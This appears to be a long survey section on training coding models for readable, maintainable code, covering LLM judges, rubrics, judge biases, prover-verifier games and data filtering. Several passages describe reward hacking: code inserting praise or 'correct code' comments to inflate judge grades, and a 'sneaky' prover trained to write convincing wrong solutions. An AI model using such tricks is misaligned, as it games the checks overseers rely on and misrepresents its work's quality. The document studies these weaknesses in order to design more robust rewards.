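Giving a model instructions works only if they capture what the team wants. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to write them automatically. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 24 past changes to a repository, compared its attempts with the developers' actual changes, and recorded the lessons in a document. The agent then did seven later tasks with and without the document, and two language models compared the results. In the setting with the most detailed results, the version with the document won more often on avoiding redundant code (54% to 41%) but less often on matching the repository's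 style (27% to 38%), with the rest ties. Seven tasks from one repository are too few to settle much, but the document didn't help with style, which instructions should control most easily.

Instructions also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asks for one convention and all the existing code uses another. The agents tended to follow the file. Their general preferences can't explain this, because each convention appears in the file in some projects and in the code in others. The paper proposes adding a sentence that tells the agent to follow the existing code when the two conflict and to report the inconsistency.

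A developer who writes no style instructions gets whatever style the model learned in training. If the reward leaves out style, that style comes from the examples and tests the model was trained on.

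## Language-model judges with code-quality rubrics

A reward model learns its standard from thousands of comparisons, so changing that standard usually takes new data and more training. A judge works from written instructions, so a team can change its standard by editing them, for example to penalise duplicated prices, without collecting any preference pairs. It is harder to check whether the resulting grades reflect how clear the code is.

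### What a judge reads and returns

A judge's prompt contains the task and the code to grade. For a change to an existing project, the code is usually a diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. The prompt can also include other files from the project. Without them, the judge can't check whether a new function duplicates an existing one.

The judge's instructions specify what to grade and the format of the answer. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models for a single score from 0 to 20 and a short justification. Their basic prompt listed naming, structure, indentation, comments, complexity and overall clarity as criteria. Dividing the score by 20 gives a reward between 0 and 1.

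A judge can also compare two programs for the same task and pick the better one. Four samples make six pairs, and each program's reward can be the share of its three comparisons that it wins. The number of calls rises steeply with group size, so a group of 64 samples, as in *DeepSeekMath*, needs 64 absolute grades but 2,016 pairwise comparisons.

A rubric replaces the overall grade with smaller questions. In the scheme that *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes, the judge decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative for an undesirable property, and

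score = total weight of the criteria met / total of the positive weights

### Two rubrics for one change

Suppose the carrier starts delivering to islands for 6 euros more than the normal price, and the policy has to add this to the postage program with the table of price bands. One sample builds on the existing function:

```python
ISLAND_SURCHARGE = 6  # euros

def island_postage(weight):
    return postage(weight) + ISLAND_SURCHARGE
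```

Another copies the table and adds 6 to each price:

```python
def island_postage(weight):
    """Return the island price in euros. Clear and easy to maintain."""
    # Check each price band in turn
    for limit, price in [(2, 11), (10, 14), (30, 20)]:
        # Return the price if the parcel fits
        if weight <= limit:
            return price
    # The parcel is too heavy
    raise ValueError("parcel too heavy")
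```

Both pass the same tests. But when the carrier next raises a normal price, a developer will have to remember the copied table too. Here is how a careful judge might grade the two samples, first with a general rubric that suits any program and then with one written for this change:

| Rubric | Criterion | Weight | Builds on `postage` | Copies the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Names are descriptive | 2 | Yes | Yes |
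| General | A docstring explains the function | 2 | No | Yes |
| General | Comments explain the steps | 1 | No | Yes |
| General | Nesting is at most two levels deep | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Task-specific | Gets the normal price from `postage` | 3 | Yes | No |
| Task-specific | Stores the surcharge once, under a name | 2 | Yes | No |
| Task-specific | Leaves existing functions unchanged | 1 | Yes | Yes |
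| Task-specific | A docstring explains the function | 1 | No | Yes |
| Task-specific | Comments only repeat the code | −1 | No | Yes |

Under the general rubric, the copied table scores 6/6 (1.00) and the shorter solution scores 3/6 (0.50). The task-specific rubric reverses the order, giving the shorter solution 6/7 (0.86) and the copied table 1/7 (0.14). The judge made no mistakes in either case, and the rankings differ because the rubrics contain different criteria.

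The general rubric also counts explanatory text twice, once as a docstring and once as comments. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that overlapping criteria of this kind make judges less accurate and rewards worse. Its method splits broad criteria, removes redundant ones and gives less weight to correlated ones. It was tested on open-ended chat and health questions, not code.

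A task-specific rubric can fail by leaving out a criterion. Without its first two criteria, the rubric above would give both solutions 0.50. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows the same problem outside code. A rubric that a language model wrote for a factual question checked only the name of a capital, so an answer with the right capital and another factual error received the full reward.

### Rubrics from an agent that reads the repository

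Writing a rubric for each of thousands of training tasks by hand would be slow, so researchers have language models do it. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote a checklist before seeing any solution. The checklist covered whether the edits were small and local, met the request, and avoided tricks such as weakening the tests, and whether the code would run properly. Each item had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then graded solutions against the list.

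The researchers used the scores to pick one of 16 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified. With attempts from Qwen3-Coder, picking at random solved 39.6% of the tasks and picking by rubric score solved 54.2%. A judge that saw only the task and the code, with no rubric, reached 50.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 65.6%.

That is good evidence that rubrics informed by the repository help to identify working code. The evidence on quality comes from a smaller check, in which GPT-5 reviewed the rubric's verdicts on 100 tasks. For solutions that passed their tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, such as the objection that a change treated a symptom and missed its cause. It rated the other 46% as redundant, too specific about how to solve the task, or in conflict with the request. If the rubric were used as a training reward, those objections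 would penalise good code.

### Training on judges' grades

*CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) was an early attempt to train models on a judge's grades of code. GPT-3.5 graded models' answers on several coding preferences, including readability. Preference tuning then made a model more likely to produce the higher-graded answer in a pair and less likely to produce the lower-graded one. Under the dataset's readability principles, which are much like the general rubric above, code should have brief comments and documentation that explain its logic and purpose.

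Kadam points out that GPT-3.5 also graded the tuned model. A higher grade after tuning therefore shows that the model learned what GPT-3.5 grades highly. If GPT-3.5 overrated comments, the error would affect both the training data and the evaluation.

Newer work uses rubric grades directly as reinforcement-learning rewards, but mostly for qualities other than readability and maintainability. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 12,000 programming problems, each with its own rubric, and combined the grades with test results. Grading each step of an answer beat grading the whole answer by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points on four benchmarks. Whole-answer grading did not beat a baseline without rubrics on two of the four. These figures are all pass rates, which do not measure readability.

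*RULER* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that writes SVG, a language for describing pictures. Its rubrics are specific to each request, and the judge applies them to the finished picture rather than the code, so duplicated shapes and meaningless names in the file would not lower the score if the picture were right.

*Autorubric* (2026) illustrates such training with an experiment on following instructions, using about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Answers to held-out prompts became a third shorter, so rubric rewards don't always lead to longer output. The judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. A second judge graded new answers from the model before and after training. Its scores changed in the same direction, but the researchers called this check inconclusive.

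Gagar, the method described in the section on developer preferences, is still the closest match to a readability reward. It uses an agent to rank the solutions that pass their tests. Kadam counted 13 studies that used another language model to filter or grade code when training for readability or maintainability. He found none that checked how much of the effect came from length.

### Whether judges agree with developers

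Ouédraogo and colleagues ran the largest test of how well language models judge readability. In their benchmark, CoReEval, ten models graded 656 code snippets that people had already rated. The models were run with many prompts and settings, which produced 1.4 million grades. The correlation with human ratings was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. The Scalabrino model did slightly better on Java, at 0.31.

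The judges were also more lenient than the human raters, rating 65% of the snippets readable compared with 44%. The judges' justifications mostly mentioned comments (24% of mentions), naming (23%), indentation (18%) and structure (18%), while overall clarity made up only 8%.

Giving the judges better criteria changed their justifications more than their scores. One version of the prompt listed six aspects of readability on which developers tend to agree, including nesting and a clear goal. With this prompt, the share of justifications for ordinary Java code that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%, but the average distance from the human rating on a five-point scale stayed almost the same (0.98 with the basic prompt, 1.00 with the new one). For Java test code, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Both prompts asked for a single overall score, so the comparison didn't test a rubric that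 adds up separate verdicts.

CoReEval's models are now old, and six of the ten had 7 billion parameters or fewer. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) gave one of CoReEval's prompts to two current models and averaged three grades for each program. They compared these judges with older formulas and with their own model, BTTF, which combines 11 features. Some features are simple, such as line length, and others measure how unlikely the names and values in the code are, based on a small language model's probabilities. The table shows how each method's scores correlate with people's ratings.

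| Set of human ratings | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Posnett formula | BTTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer, short Java snippets | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Scalabrino, Java methods | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Dorn, snippets in Java, Python and CUDA | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Schnappinger, Java classes | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| JetBrains, AI-written Java | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
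| MBJP, 17 Java programs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

On average, GPT-6.1 barely beats the Posnett formula, which dates from 2011 and uses three features. However, the formula was fitted to the Buse and Weimer ratings, the set GPT-6.1 predicts worst. Without that set, the average correlations are 0.60 for GPT-6.1, 0.48 for the Posnett formula and 0.63 for BTTF. GPT-6.1 has the highest correlation on the AI-written programs, which are the most relevant to training. BTTF's averages may be slightly too high, because Wang and Barr chose its features using all six sets.

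Mixing languages may account for some of the improvement to 0.52 on the Dorn set, which looks big because CoReEval's judges did no better than chance on the set's Python and CUDA snippets. People rated 55% of the Python snippets readable but only 16% of the CUDA ones, so a judge could do fairly well by marking down all CUDA code.

Sergeyuk and colleagues note that in earlier studies, individual raters' scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average score. A current judge, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, therefore predicts the average opinion about as well as an ordinary rater does. But a training run applies one judge's quirks to every program, whereas the quirks of a panel of raters partly cancel out.

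A judge can identify a snippet's faults and still give it a high grade. One snippet has three statements, including a call whose last line is 116 characters long, and 121 people rated it 2.6 out of 5 on average. GPT-6.1 listed the long call, a variable named `p` and some unexplained boolean arguments as faults, then gave the snippet 18 out of 20. Grading each fault separately might prevent this, because the grade would then be calculated from the deductions.

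Wang and Barr also ran a test closer to the comparisons in GRPO. They took 200 classes from well-known Java and Python projects and made each one worse in up to 13 ways, for example by replacing names, removing comments or inserting irrelevant code. GPT-6.1 gave the damaged version a lower grade in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases. It was less reliable when the change affected only how expressions were written, such as writing ordinary numbers in hexadecimal (75% in Java).

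Wang and Barr caution that much of this damage was obvious, and two samples from a policy will usually differ more subtly. All 13 changes also made the code worse, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when code looks more polished but isn't clearer, which is a change a policy would be likely to learn.

### What can shift a grade

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested changes of that kind on judges of correctness. They took human-written solutions to programming problems and made edits that left each program's behaviour unchanged. These are the results for GPT-4o on Python:

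| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| A function that nothing uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| A comment implying that the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

A two-word comment made GPT-4o accept about a third more of the wrong programs. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models, but adding eight raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 37% to 53%.

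These judges were assessing correctness, which none of the edits affected. A readability judge should mark down random names and unused functions. Current models seem to do so, since GPT-6.1 gave lower grades to 99% of the Java classes with worse names and to all of those with irrelevant code. The comment claiming that the code is correct is more worrying, because it doesn't help a reader either. The copied island table contains a similar claim, "Clear and easy to maintain", and no published test seems to measure how much such a claim raises a readability grade.

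The text around the code also affects judges' decisions. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) kept pairs of answers fixed and added cues to the prompt, such as a hint that one answer was a refined version or came from an expert. Judges became more likely to choose the answer that the cue favoured. Irrelevant text alone cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77% to 63%.

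According to Kadam's review, general-purpose judges also tend to be influenced by which answer comes first and to prefer longer answers and answers from their own model. The order effect also appears with code. In one study the review cites, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

Judges also make random errors. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), 9% to 15% of readability gradings gave different scores when repeated. These errors slow learning but don't move the model in a consistent direction. Suppose four samples are equally clear and deserve 14 out of 20, but one gets 15 by chance. GRPO gives that sample an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only program that passed. On the next prompt, the extra point will go to a program with different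 features, and over thousands of prompts most of these effects cancel.

Now suppose the extra point always goes to the program whose docstring describes it as easy to maintain. The advantage is still 1.73, but every such group pushes the policy in the same direction, so it learns to write that sentence. Once all four samples contain it, they all get 15 and the reward stops reinforcing the sentence, but the policy keeps writing it.

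| Error in the grades | Effect on a policy trained with GRPO |
|---|---|
| Scores vary between repeated gradings | Mostly averages out |
| Every program gets two points too many | None, because GRPO subtracts the group mean |
| Clear and very clear programs both get 18 | No signal to separate them |
| The first program in a pair tends to win | Averages out if the order is random |
| Comments, length or claims of quality raise the score | The policy learns to add them |
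| Code in the judge's own style scores higher | The policy moves towards that style |

The leniency that Ouédraogo and colleagues found is therefore mostly harmless if it raises every score by the same amount, but harmful if it gives good programs the same few scores. Their correlations can't show which of the remaining errors are systematic. Two judges with a correlation of 0.5 could have very different effects in training if one made random mistakes and the other always gave too much credit for comments.

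### Ways to make the grades more reliable

Order effects have the simplest remedy. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the programs swapped the second time, and a win counts only if both verdicts agree. Zhao and colleagues recommend this check, which doubles the number of calls. It doesn't correct for the effects of length or comments, because swapping the order leaves the programs themselves unchanged.

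Removing text that the policy can use to persuade the judge should also help. Raghavendra and colleagues graded only the final code and left out the agent's account of its work, because earlier research had found that such accounts can influence verdicts. Docstrings and comments are part of the code, so they need separate treatment. One option is to grade structure on a copy without comments, then use a second call to check whether the comments add information that isn't clear from the code.

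Length control estimates how much of the grade depends on length alone and subtracts it. Kadam had a length-controlled judge regrade a third of the submissions to FrontierCode, a benchmark with its own rubric grader. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.86, so length apparently didn't determine most of that grader's ranking. However, those submissions didn't come from policies trained to score well with the grader, and length could matter more after such training. Length control can also remove real differences in quality, since the first island solution is better partly because it is shorter.

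Using several judges reduces errors that they don't share. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) combined several ways of prompting a judge. The combination agreed with human scores better than every earlier method tested, by at least 5.9% on each of four datasets. The datasets covered code, repairs and summaries, not readability in particular. If half the variance of each judge's error is common to all of them, averaging four judges' scores reduces the error variance by 37.5%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. A policy can still exploit the errors they share, such as a bias toward comments.

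Asking judges for evidence before a verdict has had mixed results. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging, the edits shifted its accuracy on wrong programs by an average of 4.1 points instead of 8.4. But its overall accuracy on unedited programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

Calibration on human labels has the best results on readability itself, if BTTF counts as calibration. BTTF uses language models only to take measurements and sets the weights from human ratings. When Wang and Barr left out one set of ratings at a time and tested on it, BTTF still averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 for GPT-6.1. But BTTF is a fixed formula with known features, so a policy could learn to write short lines and predictable names without making the code easier to change.

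Calibrating the judge's prompt has worked less well. Ouédraogo and colleagues found that adding graded examples increased the average gap between the judge's ratings and human ratings from 0.89 to 1.08. Vitale and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, which also limit what calibration can achieve.

When a judge supplies the reward, the most useful labels would come from developers comparing pairs of code samples that differ in one suspicious feature, such as a docstring that praises the code. If the judge gives a higher grade to the sample with that feature and the developers don't prefer it, a policy could exploit the feature. The team would need to repeat the test with samples from later in training, because by then training may have led the policy to exploit other weaknesses.

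## Using a weaker model's understanding as the reward

A docstring that praises the code might raise a judge's grade without helping anyone change the code. Researchers could avoid rewarding such praise by giving a model a task that requires it to understand the program, instead of asking for its opinion. For example, a weaker model might have to raise one of the postage prices, and tests would then check the result. On this view, code is legible if a less capable reader can check it or work with it, and the reward is how often that reader succeeds.

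The main experiments with this idea have used grade-school mathematics, not code.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on word problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer and not for legibility. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one response, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary of the project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

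In the prover-verifier game, a large model called the prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model called the verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct, without seeing the right answer. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A prompt tells the prover to play either a helpful role, writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, writing wrong solutions that convince it.

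Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The solutions come from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They train a fresh prover with PPO in both roles, using problems that the verifier never trains on.
3. They add the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, to the training data for the next verifier.

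The prover's reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its batch. Here is how the rule treats four solutions:

| Final answer | Verifier's score minus the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier. The sneaky prover looks for weaknesses in the verifier so that the next verifier can learn to resist them. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By round 3, its error was subtler. It multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the remaining arithmetic correctly and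 got 75.

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. They prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scores first and the prover then gives its best response.

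The proof assumes that a prover can produce any possible solution, which no real model can. It also doesn't guarantee readable solutions, because a verifier that could work out every answer itself would meet both conditions even if the text above the answer were nonsense.

This may help explain why the size of the verifier mattered. Training went similarly with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. One with a ten-thousandth of the compute made training unstable, and the prover filled its solutions with empty sentences about "useful notations". Kirchner and colleagues suspect that some tasks are beyond a very small verifier, and that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier its own size, but they couldn't rule out poorly chosen training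 settings as the cause.

### The tests with people

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, they found its solutions about as easy to check as those from the model before reinforcement learning, and the prover solved many more problems than that model.

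The game therefore prevented the loss of legibility that correctness training causes, but it didn't make solutions clearer than they were at the start, when the model had just been trained on maths that included human-written derivations.

People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, which suggests that people and small verifiers share some weaknesses. But this result comes from a pilot with only ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their answers. In the same pilot, the researchers tested a simpler game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. This game made the verifier harder to fool but did not significantly improve people's accuracy.

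### The legibility tax

The prover-verifier game made solutions clearer but improved accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone, a shortfall known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training.

One likely cause is that the prover has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. A false start may help the prover but confuse the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model for each task, and Kim and Lee tried this. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work into a form the verifier can check.

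The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role it must keep the solver's final answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the sneaky role it sees the true answer and must argue for a different one. Kim and Lee proved that this game is at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every faithful translation with a correct answer, and the verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer. The solver can still be wrong at equilibrium, in which case the faithful translation is wrong too and the verifier rejects it.

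They used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion as verifier. These are the results on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The 22.3% probably overstates the advantage over the ordinary game, because Kim and Lee didn't let that game's prover reason before it wrote its proof. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score.

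They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, and one of their printed examples gives reason for doubt. In that example, people borrow 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator works out 42 and 126, then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. The first version was wordy but included that step.

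### Applying the idea to code

Kirchner and colleagues mention coding only as a direction for future work. A translator that rewrites code would be easier to supervise in one respect, because tests can compare the rewritten program with the original on many inputs, whereas Kim and Lee could compare only final answers. But a verifier that predicts whether code is correct would mostly duplicate the tests. To produce a reward for code quality, the weaker model needs a task that depends on how the program is written.

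| Task for the weaker model | Reward for the policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the program's output for a given input, without running it | Share of outputs predicted correctly | The policy can write example outputs in comments |
| Find a fault that researchers have planted | Share of faults located | A lucky guess is more likely in a short program |
| Make a requested change | Share of changes that pass new tests | The result depends on which changes researchers request |

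The first two tasks measure comprehension and the third measures maintainability, so they can favour different programs. In the island-delivery example from the previous section, one solution adds 6 euros to the normal price and the other copies the whole price table with 6 already added to each price. To predict the island price of a 5 kg parcel, a reader of the copied table finds 14, while a reader of the other solution has to look up 8 and add 6. Output prediction could therefore reward the duplication. But raising the normal price for that band, and the island price with it, takes two edits in the solution with the copied table and one edit in the other.

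A change can also earn partial credit. *CROCODIL* (2026), which deals with code editing, uses this formula:

score = 0.2 × builds + 0.4 × old tests passed + 0.4 × new tests passed

The old tests are those the program passed before the edit, and the new tests are those it failed. Suppose the carrier raises the middle price from 8 to 9 euros, and six tests check both postage functions at 1, 5 and 20 kg. Given the surcharge program, the weaker model changes only the 3 in `postage` to a 4. The program still builds, so it earns the 0.2. At 5 kg, `postage` now gives the right price but the return price is still wrong, so one of the two new tests passes. The edit also wrongly raises the `postage` price at 20 kg, so three of the four old tests pass. The score is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. In the table program, changing the 8 to a 9 is enough for a score of 1.

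*CROCODIL* scores the edit itself. For a legibility reward, the policy that wrote the original program would receive the score.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

A weaker model may fail at a change by bad luck, so the reward has to average over several attempts. Suppose it makes ten attempts on each of two programs and succeeds 6 times with version A and 9 times with version B. The difference in success rates is 0.3, and its standard error is

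√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 0.18

The difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. If both programs had a true success rate of 75%, a gap of 0.3 or more would appear about one time in five. With 40 attempts on each program, the standard error would fall to 0.09.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more attempts. If the true rates are 70% and 80%, it takes about 150 attempts per program for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. With ten attempts each, the worse program scores higher in roughly 22% of comparisons.

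Most of this noise averages out over a training run, as a judge's random errors do, but the attempts take a lot of compute. Ten attempts on each program in a group of 64 means 640 edits for one prompt, and every edited program then has to be tested. Giving all the programs in a group the same change requests would at least ensure that none scores lower because its requests were harder.

The weaker model also can't be too weak or too strong. If it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, its results won't show which programs are easier to understand.

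### Experiments that come close

No published study seems to have trained a code model on a weaker model's success at these tasks. The nearest experiment with code used human readers and no reinforcement learning. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) wanted to learn how to split a program into parts so that people could fix it faster. They had 30 programmers repair faulty solutions to contest problems.

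The researchers measured the share of tests that a program passed at each moment of the repair and added this up over the session, so a rewrite scored well if people could fix it quickly and completely. They showed GPT-4 examples of rewrites that had helped to different degrees, together with the programmers' comments, and had it produce and rank new ones. They kept a rewrite only if it gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases.

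On 30 new problems, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the rewritten programs, compared with 30% of the originals. Experts fully repaired 90% of the rewritten programs, compared with 56.7% of the originals. A simple rule that moved every condition and loop into its own function to reduce cyclomatic complexity helped less.

When people had to say which of two rewrites would help them more, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples from the repair sessions, and GPT-4 did better. This is a strong argument for measuring whether readers succeed instead of asking what they prefer, although the programs were buggy contest solutions and the rewrites came with written descriptions of each part.

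In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used weaker models as readers of reasoning about maths, science and logic rather than code. They gave two small models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models could finish the problem. Across 12 stronger models, higher accuracy went with somewhat less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for usefulness. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and ranked first for usefulness.

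The two small models ranked the stronger ones in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. A reward based on one small model might therefore suit other small models too. Roytburg and colleagues didn't train any model on their measure.

### Whether people would benefit too

A small model might understand code better when it has a comment on every line, uses very common patterns, or repeats code instead of referring to another part of the program. A policy rewarded for the small model's understanding would learn to write that way, even if developers found the result tedious or harder to change. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners passed only 32.5% of comprehension tasks on model-written code, and their success had no clear relationship to the presence of comments.

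Kirchner and colleagues' result is the best evidence that training a model to write for a smaller one can help people, but it concerns short solutions to simple maths problems. For code, Wen and colleagues found that rewrites that helped programmers also helped GPT-4 judge whether programs were correct, raising its accuracy from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. GPT-4's attempts at repair increased the share of working programs by 2.9 and 6.2 percentage points respectively when it started from the rewrites, but didn't increase it when it started from the originals. This shows that code rewritten to help people can also help a model, but the reward would rely on code that helps a model also helping people.

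*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares models with people more directly. Seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters predicted the outputs of 20 short functions, each in its original form and in four deliberately obscured versions. Fifty students had already done the same tasks. For the four models trained to reason before answering, accuracy correlated with the students' accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three, including two specialised in code, the correlation was 0.02 to 0.10.

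Phi-4 Mini matched the students best, with a correlation of 0.47, but it would make a poor source of rewards. It got only 3–6% of the outputs right, so almost every program would receive a reward of zero. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is a better candidate, with a correlation of 0.37 and an accuracy of 52–64%. However, misleading variable names reduced its accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the students, so a reward based on it might put too much weight on names.

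*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2025) compared a model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token, with brain recordings from 24 programmers reading short Java snippets. Some snippets contained constructs known to confuse people, such as changing a variable in the middle of a calculation. At these constructs, the perplexity of a 32-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.47 with the brain signal for confusion, compared with 0.05 in the matching parts of the versions without them.

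That agreement doesn't seem to extend to whole programs. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) found only weak correlations between a snippet's perplexity and people's comprehension (0.18 for 50 Java methods and 0.26 for 20 shorter functions, neither statistically significant). Across 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand, the old version had the higher perplexity only 47% of the time. This test is the most relevant because GRPO makes the same kind of comparison.

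Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue more broadly that models and people find different code difficult. They used about 300 features, such as code length and cyclomatic complexity, to predict whether a model would correctly judge a program's output. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.63, while a neural network trained on the code itself scored 0.86. But Scalabrino's study of 121 metrics showed that such features don't predict people's understanding well either, so the low score isn't good evidence that models and people differ. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) reports that models' wrong predictions are associated with higher complexity on all four metrics tested.

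Perplexity also differs from the signal a reward would use, because a model can assign a token low probability and still work out what the program does. A better test could use the 171 reviewed changes and have a small reasoning model predict the outputs of both versions of the code, or make the same further change to each. If the model did no better with the versions that reviewers preferred, its success would be a poor reward for code that people have to read.

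## Fine-tuning on code selected or rewritten for quality

A quality signal can also be used to train a model without reinforcement learning. Researchers score a collection of programs with a linter, metric or judge before training, then train the model to imitate the ones that score well. They can filter the collection, rewrite it, or turn it into preference pairs. Each program needs scoring only once, whereas GRPO has to score every new sample, so signals that take a lot of time or compute become practical.

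Fine-tuning on code selected or rewritten for quality only works if models pick up quality from their training examples. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that code smells, which are signs of poor design such as a function with too many parameters, correlated highly between model-written and human-written code. The paper suggests that the training data causes the smells in model-written code. But a hard task could produce smells in both, so a better test is to change the training data and see whether the smells in the model's code change.

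### Filtering examples by score

An influential early filter was the one for phi-1, a small Microsoft code model. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, started with more than 35 million Python files and snippets:

1. GPT-4 judged the educational value of about 100,000 of them for a student learning basic coding concepts.
2. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict those judgements.
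3. They used the classifier to select the most educational part of the whole collection, about 6 billion tokens out of 35 billion.

A model with 350 million parameters solved 17.68% of the HumanEval tasks after training on the filtered code, compared with 12.19% after longer training on the unfiltered code. The final phi-1 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 50.6%, but its training data also included textbooks and exercises generated by GPT-3.5.

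These figures measure only correctness, and educational value is different from maintainability. For example, one file shown as having low educational value mostly sets the starting values for an editor plug-in. A student would learn little from it, but working programs need such code.

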